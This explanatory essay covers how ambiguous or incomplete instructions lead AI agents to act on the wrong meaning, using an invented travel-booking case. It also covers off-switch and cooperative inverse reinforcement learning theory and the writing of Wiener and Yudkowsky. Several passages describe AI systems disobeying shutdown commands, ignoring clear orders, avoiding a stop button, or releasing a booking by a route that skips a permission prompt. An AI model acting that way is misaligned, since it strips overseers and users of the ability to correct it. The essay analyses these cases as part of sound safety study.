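# Ambiguous instructions and misread messages between people and AI systems, and the harm they cause

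## How a question or an instruction gets misread

A misreading happens when a person or an AI system takes a message to mean something the sender did not intend. An AI system can misread a person's instruction, and a person can misread a system's question. With a chatbot that only writes text, the usual result is a useless answer and a second try. The harm is greater with an agent, an AI system that also takes actions with tools, such as deleting files or booking travel, because it can act on the wrong meaning before anyone notices the mistake.

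In an invented case, a woman at a conference is booked on the 18:00 flight home, and an AI agent with access to her bookings manages her trip. At 15:00, during the last session, the agent sends her the message "Will you stay?" The question is whether she will stay overnight instead of taking her flight. She reads it in the lecture hall, where people have started to leave, and thinks it is about staying until the session ends at 16:00. She replies "yes", and the agent gives up her seat and books a hotel room.

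| Option | Before her answer | After her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the session out, then take the 18:00 flight | Open | Gone |
| Leave the session early, then take the 18:00 flight | Open | Gone |
| Stay overnight and travel the next day | Open | Open |
| Buy another seat for the same evening | Not needed | Only if one is left, at that day's price |

She lost the option she wanted because she said she wanted it. Nobody lied, since she truthfully answered the question she had in mind. The program didn't violate any instructions, and its aim was to arrange the trip she preferred.

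Giving up the seat is an irreversible action, meaning that undoing it is either impossible or much harder than asking first. The opposite error would have done little harm. If she had meant the night and the program had kept the seat for another hour, she could still have given it up at 16:00. One can quantify this difference to work out when a second question is worth asking.

### Ambiguous messages and missing information

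A message is underspecified when, together with its context, it does not settle what the sender wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that a request can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. For example, "Will you stay?" has one sensible reading on a hotel's booking page under the heading "Tuesday night".

A message can fall short because it is ambiguous, meaning that its words allow two or more reasonable readings, as the program's question did. It can also fall short because it has missing information, meaning that the sender never stated a needed goal, fact or restriction. Suppose the visitor had written "sort out my evening" that morning and never mentioned that she must be home to take her son to school. No word in that instruction has a double meaning, but the program could still cause her serious trouble because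 she left out that restriction.

The line between ambiguous and underspecified messages is not sharp. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts an expression as underspecified if it lacks a component people normally expect with it. People normally expect "stay" to come with an "until when", which the program left out, and the two readings fill it in differently. The message still counts as ambiguous here because a reader can find both meanings in the words.

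For agents, it also matters which part of a task is unclear. In *AM-Bench*, a set of test tasks for agents, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the goal (what the end result should be), the context (which files, sources or people the task concerns) and the constraints (what the agent may and may not do along the way). Each can be ambiguous or missing. In one task, they make the goal ambiguous by replacing a precise request to count the lines of a file with a request for a suitable summary. In another version, they name the file but don't say what to produce, so the goal is missing. In a scheduling task, they remove a constraint by deleting the sentence that forbids access to certain material.

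An agent that was not given the deleted sentence may finish the task but break the rule, so Huang and colleagues score completion (whether the agent finished the task) separately from compliance (whether it kept to the restrictions on how to do it). The visitor's case involves a missing constraint as well as an ambiguous question, because nobody had told the program never to release a seat based on one word.

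Missing information is usually thought to be harder to spot than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), which uses "underspecified" only for missing information, argues that ambiguity tends to be easy to notice because the competing readings are in the request, whereas an unmentioned fact leaves no trace. The point about missing information seems right. The point about ambiguity holds for a reader who is looking for a second meaning, but the visitor had no reason to look, because the lecture hall had already suggested a reading that made sense.

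### Two misreadings in one exchange

In the story, the visitor misread the question, and the program then misread her answer. Her "yes" meant "until four o'clock", but the program took it to mean "until tomorrow". In other cases, the person's own words are ambiguous and only the program misreads them. For example, a person might write "cancel tonight", meaning a dinner reservation, and the program cancels her flight.

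Neither party in the story felt confused, which is typical. *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes not understanding from misunderstanding. Someone who does not understand has found no interpretation, or has found several and cannot choose, and knows it. Someone who misunderstands has an interpretation that seems complete and correct, and at first notices no problem. The visitor wasn't puzzled, so she answered instead of asking a clarifying question, which is a question asked before acting to find out which meaning the sender intended.

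Hirst and colleagues also describe how misunderstandings can come to light. The person who misunderstood may find that the other's next remark makes sense only if an earlier one meant something else, or the other party may notice that the reply would have fitted a different question. Either way, the conversation has to continue for another turn or two. In the travel case, the next turn is a hotel confirmation, and by then someone on the waiting list might have the seat.

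People often misread each other. Humphreys-Jones (1986) collected one hundred misunderstandings from everyday interaction in a diary and found nineteen types. A diary can only include misunderstandings that somebody noticed, so the collection gives little indication of how many go unnoticed.

### Why people leave things unsaid

People don't spell everything out when they talk, and there are good reasons for that. The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated talk as a cooperative activity in which each party contributes what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and put more specific maxims under it. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (he was less sure of the "no more"), say what they believe to be true and have evidence for, and be relevant, clear, brief and orderly.

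Because hearers expect speakers to follow these maxims, speakers can leave a lot out. In one of Grice's examples, a man by his car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She doesn't say that the garage is open or sells petrol, but he can work that out because her remark would be irrelevant if she thought the garage was shut.

To work out what a speaker means, Grice wrote, a hearer draws on the usual meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, and background knowledge. All of this must also be available to both parties, and both must know or assume that it is. The travel case did not meet that condition. The program had the flight booking and the price of a room, while the visitor had a speaker, a clock and a row of emptying chairs in view. Each message was relevant and brief in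 its sender's context, but each side acted as if the other shared that context.

Grice offers a second explanation for her short answer. He wrote that people often give information, like money, without knowing how the recipient will use it. A speaker who can't foresee the use can't foresee which details the hearer will need. The visitor believed she was telling a program how long she would sit in a room. If she had known that a seat depended on her reply, she would have written a longer one.

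Grice explains how hearers work out what a cooperative speaker left unsaid, but he says much less about what happens when two cooperative parties reach different interpretations and neither finds out. His discussion of ambiguity covers only the deliberate kind, which the speaker means the hearer to notice, as in a line of poetry.

### How speakers check that they were understood

The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that uttering a question is not enough to ask it. The speaker presents an utterance, and the partner must then accept it by giving evidence of having understood. This process, which they call grounding, ends when both believe that the partner has understood well enough for current purposes.

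A listener can show that she has understood by nodding, saying "uh huh", or just continuing to pay attention. Very often she gives a fitting reply, and the speaker takes that as proof that she understood. Clark and Brennan use a film joke to illustrate a reply that doesn't fit. A woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, and he answers that he is ticklish, so she rephrases.

"Yes" can answer almost any question that begins with "will you". It fit both readings of "stay" equally well, so it gave the program no evidence about which one the visitor had in mind, and nothing about the answer showed that this evidence was missing. McRoy and Hirst explain in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference* that people in a conversation go by their expectations and presume that they understand each other as long as nothing unusual turns up.

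People have better checks than this and use them when details matter. One is to restate what was said in different words. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had pairs of people talk to each other to put a set of hard-to-describe figures into the same order, without seeing each other's set. One speaker describes a person who seems to be carrying something that sticks out to the left. The partner asks whether that is the guy pointing to the left again, and the speaker says yes. This "yes" is much better evidence of understanding than the visitor's, because it confirms a description that the listener had to produce herself. People also repeat what they hear. In a study of British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time.

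People don't always check like this because it takes work, and Clark and Brennan hold that people try to keep the joint effort of both parties as small as they can. The effort required depends on the medium. Typing takes more effort than speaking, so people use fewer words, and on a screen they have no tone of voice or glance at the door to help them. How much people check also depends on the stakes. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Don has arranged to meet Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that Michael understood him.

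That adjustment works only if the person making it knows the stakes. Clark and Brennan mention that partners sometimes set different standards, as when a father keeps testing a five-year-old who is already sure he understands the game. In the travel case, the visitor reasonably set a low standard for a question about an hour in a lecture hall. Only the program had access to the information that a seat was at stake, but its standard was no higher than hers.

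*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) covers agents that research a question and write a long answer. It sorts their reactions to an unclear query into three types: the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of having noticed. For a written answer, stating the assumption is often good enough, because a reader who sees that it is wrong can discard the answer. It helps less when the agent has already acted on the assumption. If an agent says "I take it you are staying overnight and have released your flight", the traveller learns of the assumption only after the seat has been released.

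An agent that is about to do something irreversible has to state its assumption and then wait. Software outside the model can do some of this. The harness, which gives a model its tools, manages its context and runs its actions, can issue a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before it runs. A woman listening to a lecture would have had no other plausible way to read the prompt "Give up your seat on the 18:00 flight?"

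### Three other causes that look the same from outside

A lost seat does not prove that anybody misread anything. The same program could have harmed the same traveller in four different ways:

- Misreading: she says yes to the rest of the session, and the program gives up her seat for the night.
- An instruction understood and ignored: she writes "keep my seat whatever happens", the program interprets this correctly, and it gives up the seat anyway.
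- An error of fact: the program keeps the seat but orders her taxi for 18:30, because its timetable has the flight leaving at 20:00.
- A bad goal: her employer tells the program to spend as little as possible on travel, and it puts her on a night bus.

Clearer wording fixes only misreadings. An agent that ignores a clear order will ignore a clearer one, and rephrasing a question won't correct an error in the timetable used to answer it. If the goal is bad, clearer wording can make things worse because the program pursues the wrong thing more exactly. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of King Midas, who got what he wished for but not what he wanted, although the gods understood his request.

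One common way to sort harms from AI is by what the system knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to such harm. Its example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. A misreading is also a mistake, but it deserves separate treatment because the remedy differs. An agent can look up the state of a line or the time of a flight, but it has to find out from a user what she meant by "yes".

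Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, tried to tell such causes apart in practice. Annotators read 170 failed agent runs step by step and marked the first failure from which the agent never recovered, giving it one of nine labels. Three annotators who labelled the same 30 runs agreed closely (a mean kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the distinctions are usable. The mix of causes varied a great deal with the kind of work:

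| Cause of the decisive failure | Retail customer service, 39 failed runs | Web and file tasks, 44 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored directions or the agreed plan | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| Agent misinterpreted the user's goal or constraints | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| Agent lacked information it needed to finish | 33.3% | 0% |
| Agent misinterpreted the output of a tool | 20.5% | 34.1% |

These figures are shares of failures, so they don't show how often agents misread people. The retail runs also used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Still, the figures show that misreading the user and ignoring the user are both common enough to need separate names.

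*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) gives a checklist for the AgentRx categories in which the judge determines whether the agent was pursuing the user's actual goal and whether everything it needed was already available at that step. If both are true and the agent still left the plan, it ignored its instructions, but if it pursued a different goal because it had misunderstood, it misread them. To answer both questions, the judge has to know what the user wanted. The travel program's log would show a question, a fitting answer and an action that followed from it, so a judge with only the log would mark the run as a success.

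## When an AI should act, ask again or wait

When the visitor answers "yes", the program can give up her seat, ask her again, or leave the booking alone for now. The best choice depends on how likely she is to have misread the question and how much harm a mistake would do. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how these two factors combine.

Suppose 75% of visitors in her position stay overnight. A visitor who is staying replies "yes" 90% of the time. A visitor who is flying home should say "no", but 30% of the time she thinks the question is about the session and says "yes". Out of 1,000 visitors, 675 of the 750 who stay say "yes", and so do 75 of the 250 who fly home. That makes 750 people who say "yes", and 675 of them, or 90%, are staying.

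Being 90% sure that she is staying is not enough to justify acting, because a wrong guess loses far more than a right one gains. If she is staying, giving up the seat now gains 20 euros, perhaps as a partial refund. If she is flying, it loses the equivalent of 400 euros, for a last-minute ticket and a good deal of trouble. On average, acting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 400 = −22 euros, while waiting changes nothing and is worth 0. Acting would be better than waiting only if the program were more than 95% sure (400/420) that she is staying.

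Now suppose that asking her again subtracts 1 for the interruption, and that she understands the second question perfectly. The program then gives up the seat only if she really is staying, so asking is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17.

Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information, meaning how much better someone can expect to do with an answer than without it. Without an answer, the program's best option is to wait, which is worth 0. With a perfect answer it can expect 18, before subtracting the drawbacks of asking, so asking would make sense if those drawbacks came to less than 18. An answer that could not change the program's choice would have no value, however accurate it was.

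### When a second question pays

Let *p* be the chance that the program has the wrong meaning, *G* the gain from acting on the right one, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong one, and *c* the loss from asking a question that the person will understand. Acting is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, and asking is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *c*. The gain is the same in both, so asking is better when *pL* is greater than *c*. In the example, *pL* is 40 times *c*.

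Small changes to the example lead to different choices:

| Situation after the first "yes" | Act | Wait | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | −22 | 0 | 17 | Ask |
| The program can get the seat back for 5 | 17.5 | 0 | 17 | Act |
| Half of flying visitors misread the second question too | −22 | 0 | −3 | Wait |
| The program thinks flying visitors misread the first question only 0.3% of the time | 19.5 (its estimate) | 0 | 19.0 (its estimate) | Act, wrongly |

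If the seat costs only 5 to recover, the expected loss from a mistake is 0.5, which is less than the loss from asking. An agent that stops to check every reversible step wastes its user's time.

In the third row, she may misread the second question too. If a flying visitor who misread the first question has chance *e* of misreading the second, asking is worth 17 − 40*e*, which is better than waiting only if *e* is below 0.425. If *e* is 0.45 or more, the program should keep the seat even after a second "yes", so there is no point in asking. Repeating "Will you stay?" could easily make *e* that high, because she is still in the same lecture hall and would probably make the same mistake. A question that mentions the seat would bring *e* close to zero.

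In the last row, the program puts the chance of a misreading at 0.003 instead of 0.3. After a "yes", it calculates a 99.89% chance that she is staying. It computes an expected loss of 0.44 from giving up the seat, less than it would lose by asking a question, so it gives up the seat without asking. Its arithmetic is correct, but its input is wrong, and giving up the seat is still worth −22.

### Learning what a person wants while helping her

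So far, we have treated the visitor's reply as a measurement with a known error rate. But people can also choose their words and actions to help someone understand them, and an AI system can take this into account. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person act and infers her goal, assuming that she pursues it efficiently. In the cooperative version, the robot and the human receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want, and she knows those probabilities too. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Because they share a reward, a robot that learns she wants coffee tries to get it for her instead of trying to get coffee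 for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main result is that acting efficiently is often a poor way to teach a robot what you value. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples, and the robot does not know which she values more. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each staple is worth 0.51 to her and each paperclip 0.49. Two staples would give her the most value on her own turn, 1.02, but the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward settings, a robot also learned more from demonstrations designed to teach it than from efficient ones.

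They also show that planning for both players reduces to planning for one decision-maker with incomplete information. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for what the human wants, not the whole history. The problem is still hard to solve, but Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that takes exponentially less computation and drops the assumption that the human is fully rational. In their larger examples too, the human teaches and the robot treats her actions as teaching.

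All of this assumes that the human knows what she wants and that the two players can agree on their strategies before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it is infeasible to program both sides this way in practice. The visitor didn't know that the program was trying to learn about her flight.

### Waiting for permission

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and the same two colleagues studied a simpler decision, whether an AI should let a person stop it. Their robot has one possible action, whose value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The model fits any agent that can ask permission. In the travel case, the action is giving up the seat, and the off switch is the visitor saying "no".

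If the human is rational, allowing the action exactly when it is good for her, waiting is never worse than the other two options. If the robot also thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of two amounts, the expected gain when the action is good and the expected loss when it is bad. For the seat these are 0.9 × 20 = 18 and 0.1 × 400 = 40, so waiting for permission has an advantage of 18. This is the value of a perfect second question before subtracting the burden of asking. *The Off-Switch Game* likewise compares its proof to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative.

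The robot waits because it can learn something about *U* from her answer. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would leave the choice between acting and being off to chance, and the robot would do at least as well by picking the better option itself. A robot that is already certain of *U* can't learn anything about it from her, so it waits only if she never makes a mistake.

People do make mistakes, and sometimes a robot should not defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a human who errs now and then, and a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting as

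Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises with *U*, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more valuable as the robot becomes less certain and as her choices track her interests more closely, and less valuable if she would often overrule a guess the robot has good reason to be confident in.

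Their model of human error doesn't fit misreadings well, because it makes mistakes rare when a lot is at stake. The chance that she allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β at 20, a staying visitor would wrongly refuse to give up her seat 27% of the time, but a flying visitor would wrongly agree only about twice in a billion times. That might describe someone who is careless about choices that hardly matter. But the visitor didn't know that 400 was at stake, so the size of the loss couldn't make her more careful. A program using this formula would trust her "yes" most when a mistaken "yes" would do the most damage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both the bell curve and this error formula typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality.

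The basic game also assumes that asking has no downside. If it has even a small one, waiting can be the worse choice, as the recoverable seat showed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot produces the most value when its stated uncertainty matches the evidence. They warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Adding extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for agents that can do thousands of things.

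Later versions of the off-switch game keep the basic choice but change the human's role or the source of the AI's incentive. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human of limited rationality who sends messages about her preferences, and they study the effect of a penalty for sending messages. They too find that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has an agent choose between "play" (act on its own) and "ask", and includes the original off-switch game as a special case. The agent's reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned, so it does not need to be explicitly uncertain about the human's goals.

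### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human has all the information the robot has, but the travel program had information about the seat that the visitor lacked. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the situation. They find that an AI that shares the human's goals may then do better by sometimes acting without permission, even if the human is perfectly rational.

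Their example concerns deleting files. A woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files, and her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. She knows which, and the assistant does not. The assistant receives a piece of code that works on only one version, and it can see which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
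|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell whether it has the older or the newer code. On version 1.0 she should refuse, since the possible payoffs of +3 and −5 average below zero. On version 2.0 she should agree, since −1 and +5 average above zero. The average payoff over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code then earns 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The newer code earns 0 on version 1.0, because she refuses, and 5 on version 2.0, because she agrees. The average payoff is then 7/4.

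Under that policy, she can infer from being asked that the assistant has the newer code, because she knows it asks only then. She can therefore refuse on version 1.0 without losing the cases where the older code would have worked. The visitor in the lecture hall couldn't make a similar inference because she had no way of knowing that the program asked only when a booking was at risk. Garber and colleagues also study a person who doesn't draw any inference from being asked, and find that giving such a person more information can lower the payoff for both the person and the assistant.

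The AI may also ask less when the person has better information. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks when the woman knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her a few messages can also make it ask less. But if it can tell her everything it has seen, there is always a best plan in which it leaves every decision to her. This supports naming the seat in the question, since that was the one fact she lacked.

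The results assume that asking carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round, that both players want the same outcome and understand the game, and that the human is fully rational, except in the variant where she ignores what being asked reveals. They also assume that the payoffs cover everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs may not. If so, a plan that maximises the payoff by skipping permission may not be what she wants. In deciding when an agent should ask, I would give that caveat more weight than the gain from 1 to 7/4.

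### Whether to take people literally

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the robot treat a person's behaviour as teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the person isn't teaching. In their example, a robot that already knows it may walk on the pavement watches a woman walk to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, because she is only trying to get where she is going. A pedagogic person deliberately walks on the grass to teach the robot that it is allowed.

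Suppose a person takes the pavement instead of the grass, and a robot watching her began with even odds that grass is forbidden. A literal robot, which assumes she isn't trying to teach it anything, now puts the chance at two in three. A pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching it, so it concludes that grass is certainly forbidden. If grass is allowed and she just happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot will be certain of something false.

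There are four ways to pair the two kinds of person with the two kinds of robot. The paper ranks them by the payoff that person and robot share:

| Rank | Person | Robot | Why this pair does at least as well as the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedagogic | Pedagogic | This robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person |
| 2 | Pedagogic | Literal | She has adapted her behaviour to a literal robot, and this never makes things worse |
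| 3 | Literal | Literal | This robot is the best possible partner for a literal person |
| 4 | Literal | Pedagogic | |

The right-hand column gives the full proof. It holds for any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff, as long as the robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes, and the person does at least as well by teaching a literal robot as by ignoring it. Neighbouring pairs in the ranking can tie, but treating a literal person as a teacher is never better than treating a teacher as literal.

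The visitor was only answering a question about a lecture when she said "yes". The program that put the chance of a misreading at 0.003 could have assumed that she was choosing her words to inform it about her flight, in which case she would hardly have said only "yes" if she was planning to leave.

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people each moved through a grid with three colours of tile, any of which could be safe or dangerous. Some were told that a learner would watch and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. Simulated robots then guessed which colours were safe. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even with people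 who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant.

Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it as the model predicts. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In a simulation of that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the result with real people, so those people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

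Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people better can make a robot worse at working out what they want. Predicting a person requires getting the frequency of all her actions right, while inferring her goal only requires knowing how much more likely each action is under one goal than under another. For example, a travel program could be excellent at predicting that visitors say "yes" and still be wrong about how often visitors who are flying say it.

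In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pedagogic robot, which they call pragmatic. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, only one move suits the shape she wants, but that move also suits the other shape. If the literal robot gives her shape a probability *b*, seeing the move raises this to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is below a third, it stays below a half, so the robot builds the wrong shape whatever she does. A pragmatic robot considers why she chose that move over the alternative, and can identify the right shape in one step.

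They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over it even if its model of them is inaccurate. That helps someone who is trying to correct a robot and knows how it will interpret her signals. The visitor wasn't trying to correct anything, and a stronger response to her "yes" would have made matters worse. Their proof also covers only tasks in which each goal can be matched to a distinct action.

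### When the AI's model of the person is wrong

If an AI defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, a mistake in its model of them can remove its reason to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which no order from the human helps. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to her and another that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. She knows the second action's true value and can advise the AI. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the AI values the bad outcome at +54.

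An AI with this error takes the tempting action whatever the human says. It is uncertain about what she wants, but both possibilities it considers favour that action, so it has no reason to follow her advice. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which reduces her expected payoff by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey that either.

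The off-switch theorem still holds, but it assumes that the AI has the right probabilities, and this AI does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. Carey argues that in practice designers will have to use approximations, and that a shutdown button is there for when those approximations are wrong.

A model can also go wrong by leaving something out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model lacks some of the things a person cares about obeys her less than it should, while irrelevant additions make it obey more. If the travel program's model covers prices and comfort but not the need to take a child to school, the program may treat her wish to fly tonight as a mistake. As a partial check, the paper suggests that a robot become more obedient if it is inclined to disobey the first order it receives. Under one standard way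 of estimating preferences, a robot should nearly always obey that order, so an inclination to disobey is reason to suspect its model. Blind obedience has drawbacks too, because a robot with a correct model can do better than a person who sometimes gives bad orders.

Another remedy is to make the AI less certain about what people want. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommends that models keep a range of possibilities instead of settling on one. She says this helps when a model has picked up an accidental pattern in its training, but not when people's feedback is systematically biased. A program would have this second problem if it had learned from thousands of visitors who misread the same question and never complained.

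Even so, a little doubt about the model can change the decision. Suppose the program considers two possibilities, that its figure of 0.003 is right or that the true figure is 0.3. If 0.003 is right, asking does 0.56 worse than acting at once. If 0.3 is right, asking does 39 better. After hearing "yes", the program should therefore ask if it gives the higher figure more than about a 1 in 70 chance of being right. Few designers could be sure enough of how often their own question is misread to put the chance below that. But the program can only make this comparison if it has considered the higher figure.

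The harness can enforce a fixed rule that requires a permission prompt before any cancellation, however sure the model is. In Carey's example, programming the AI to obey the shutdown command unconditionally has the same effect. The human orders the safe action, shuts the AI down if it disobeys, and can expect 0.9 instead of a loss. The protection disappears if the AI can bypass the point where the command takes effect. A travel agent could do that without hostile intent. If the prompt covers only cancellations, moving her booking to tomorrow's flight would give up tonight's seat without triggering it.

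## Whether a capable AI would misunderstand what people mean

The travel program made a mistake about its user that a perceptive human assistant might have avoided. Writers on AI safety have argued for decades about whether such mistakes will disappear as AI improves. One reason to think they will is that a system clever enough to do great harm should also be clever enough to work out what people mean. The worry under dispute is roughly that people give a machine a purpose that leaves out much of what they care about, and the machine pursues it as given. The machine may come to understand what they really meant, but it still pursues the purpose it was given, and they notice too late to stop it.

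### The purpose put into the machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner's instruction was unambiguous but incomplete, because he left out that somebody has to buy the bottles.

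Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation when his son dies in an accident at work. Wiener thought the same could happen in real life whenever two parties foreign to each other work together and one has told the other only part of the purpose. He was especially worried about machines that learn to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine could win under those rules at the cost of the country's survival.

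An incomplete purpose need not ruin anyone if there is time to correct it. The factory owner could have fixed his program in the first week if he had noticed the problem. Wiener was warning about machines whose action is too "fast and irrevocable" for people to step in. With such a machine, he wrote, people had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The travel program is a small-scale example, because it can release a seat within seconds of reading a message.

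The bottle factory couldn't misunderstand its owner, since it had no grasp of language. Another machine might understand him, but Wiener doubted that intelligence would make it obedient. He pointed out that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both clever and subservient, but that many enslaved Greek philosophers must have ended up running their Roman owners' lives.

### A rescue nobody would have wanted

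Nearly fifty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a thought experiment about a wish that goes wrong. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man in a wheelchair watches a building burn with his elderly mother inside. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. For example, if the pump resets time in 99% of the cases where a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the cases where it lands tails, the final result will be tails 99% of the time.

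The device doesn't take instructions in English. The man holds up a photo of his mother so its scanners can find her, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

To see why, suppose that without the pump, a firefighter would carry her to the pavement one time in ten, and the gas main would explode one time in ten thousand. The pavement is close to the building, so the pump keeps only one in a million of the futures where she is carried there. The explosion throws her much further, so the pump keeps one in a hundred of those futures. The rescue now has a weight of 0.1 × 0.000001, or one in ten million, and the explosion has a weight of 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The pump has made the explosion ten times as likely as the rescue without taking into account whether she survives.

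As he presses the button, the man also shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" His wording is loose, since it leaves out that she should be alive, but it does no harm because the pump can't hear it. A firefighter who heard it would have carried her out safely, because he also wants her to live and would never think of blowing up the building. The harm comes from the formula, which measures distance when the man cares about his mother, and from the pump, which has no values of its own to make up for what the formula leaves out.

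More careful wording doesn't solve this. If the man rules out explosions, his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, but it avoids futures in which anyone presses the button, and in the story a burning beam kills the man before he can reach it. An AI that treats a stop button this way is the opposite of the robot in the off-switch game, which lets a person stop it because it can learn from her choice.

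Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The man wants his mother alive, but also unhurt and not terrified. He would accept the family dog's death to save her, but probably not a stranger's. He can't list in advance every value that some strange plan might violate.

This conclusion depends on how many strange plans are available to the system. Yudkowsky makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. A travel program that can only keep a seat, release it or book a room might need only a few rules. An agent that can run any command on a company's computers is closer to the pump, because nobody can list everything it might do.

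### Would a clever machine notice its mistake?

An Outcome Pump has no intelligence, so we might hope that a highly intelligent machine would do better. Suppose engineers program an AI to maximise human pleasure, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought this story made no sense. He was making the point in online discussions before 2013 and set it out in full in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, which he posted in 2015.

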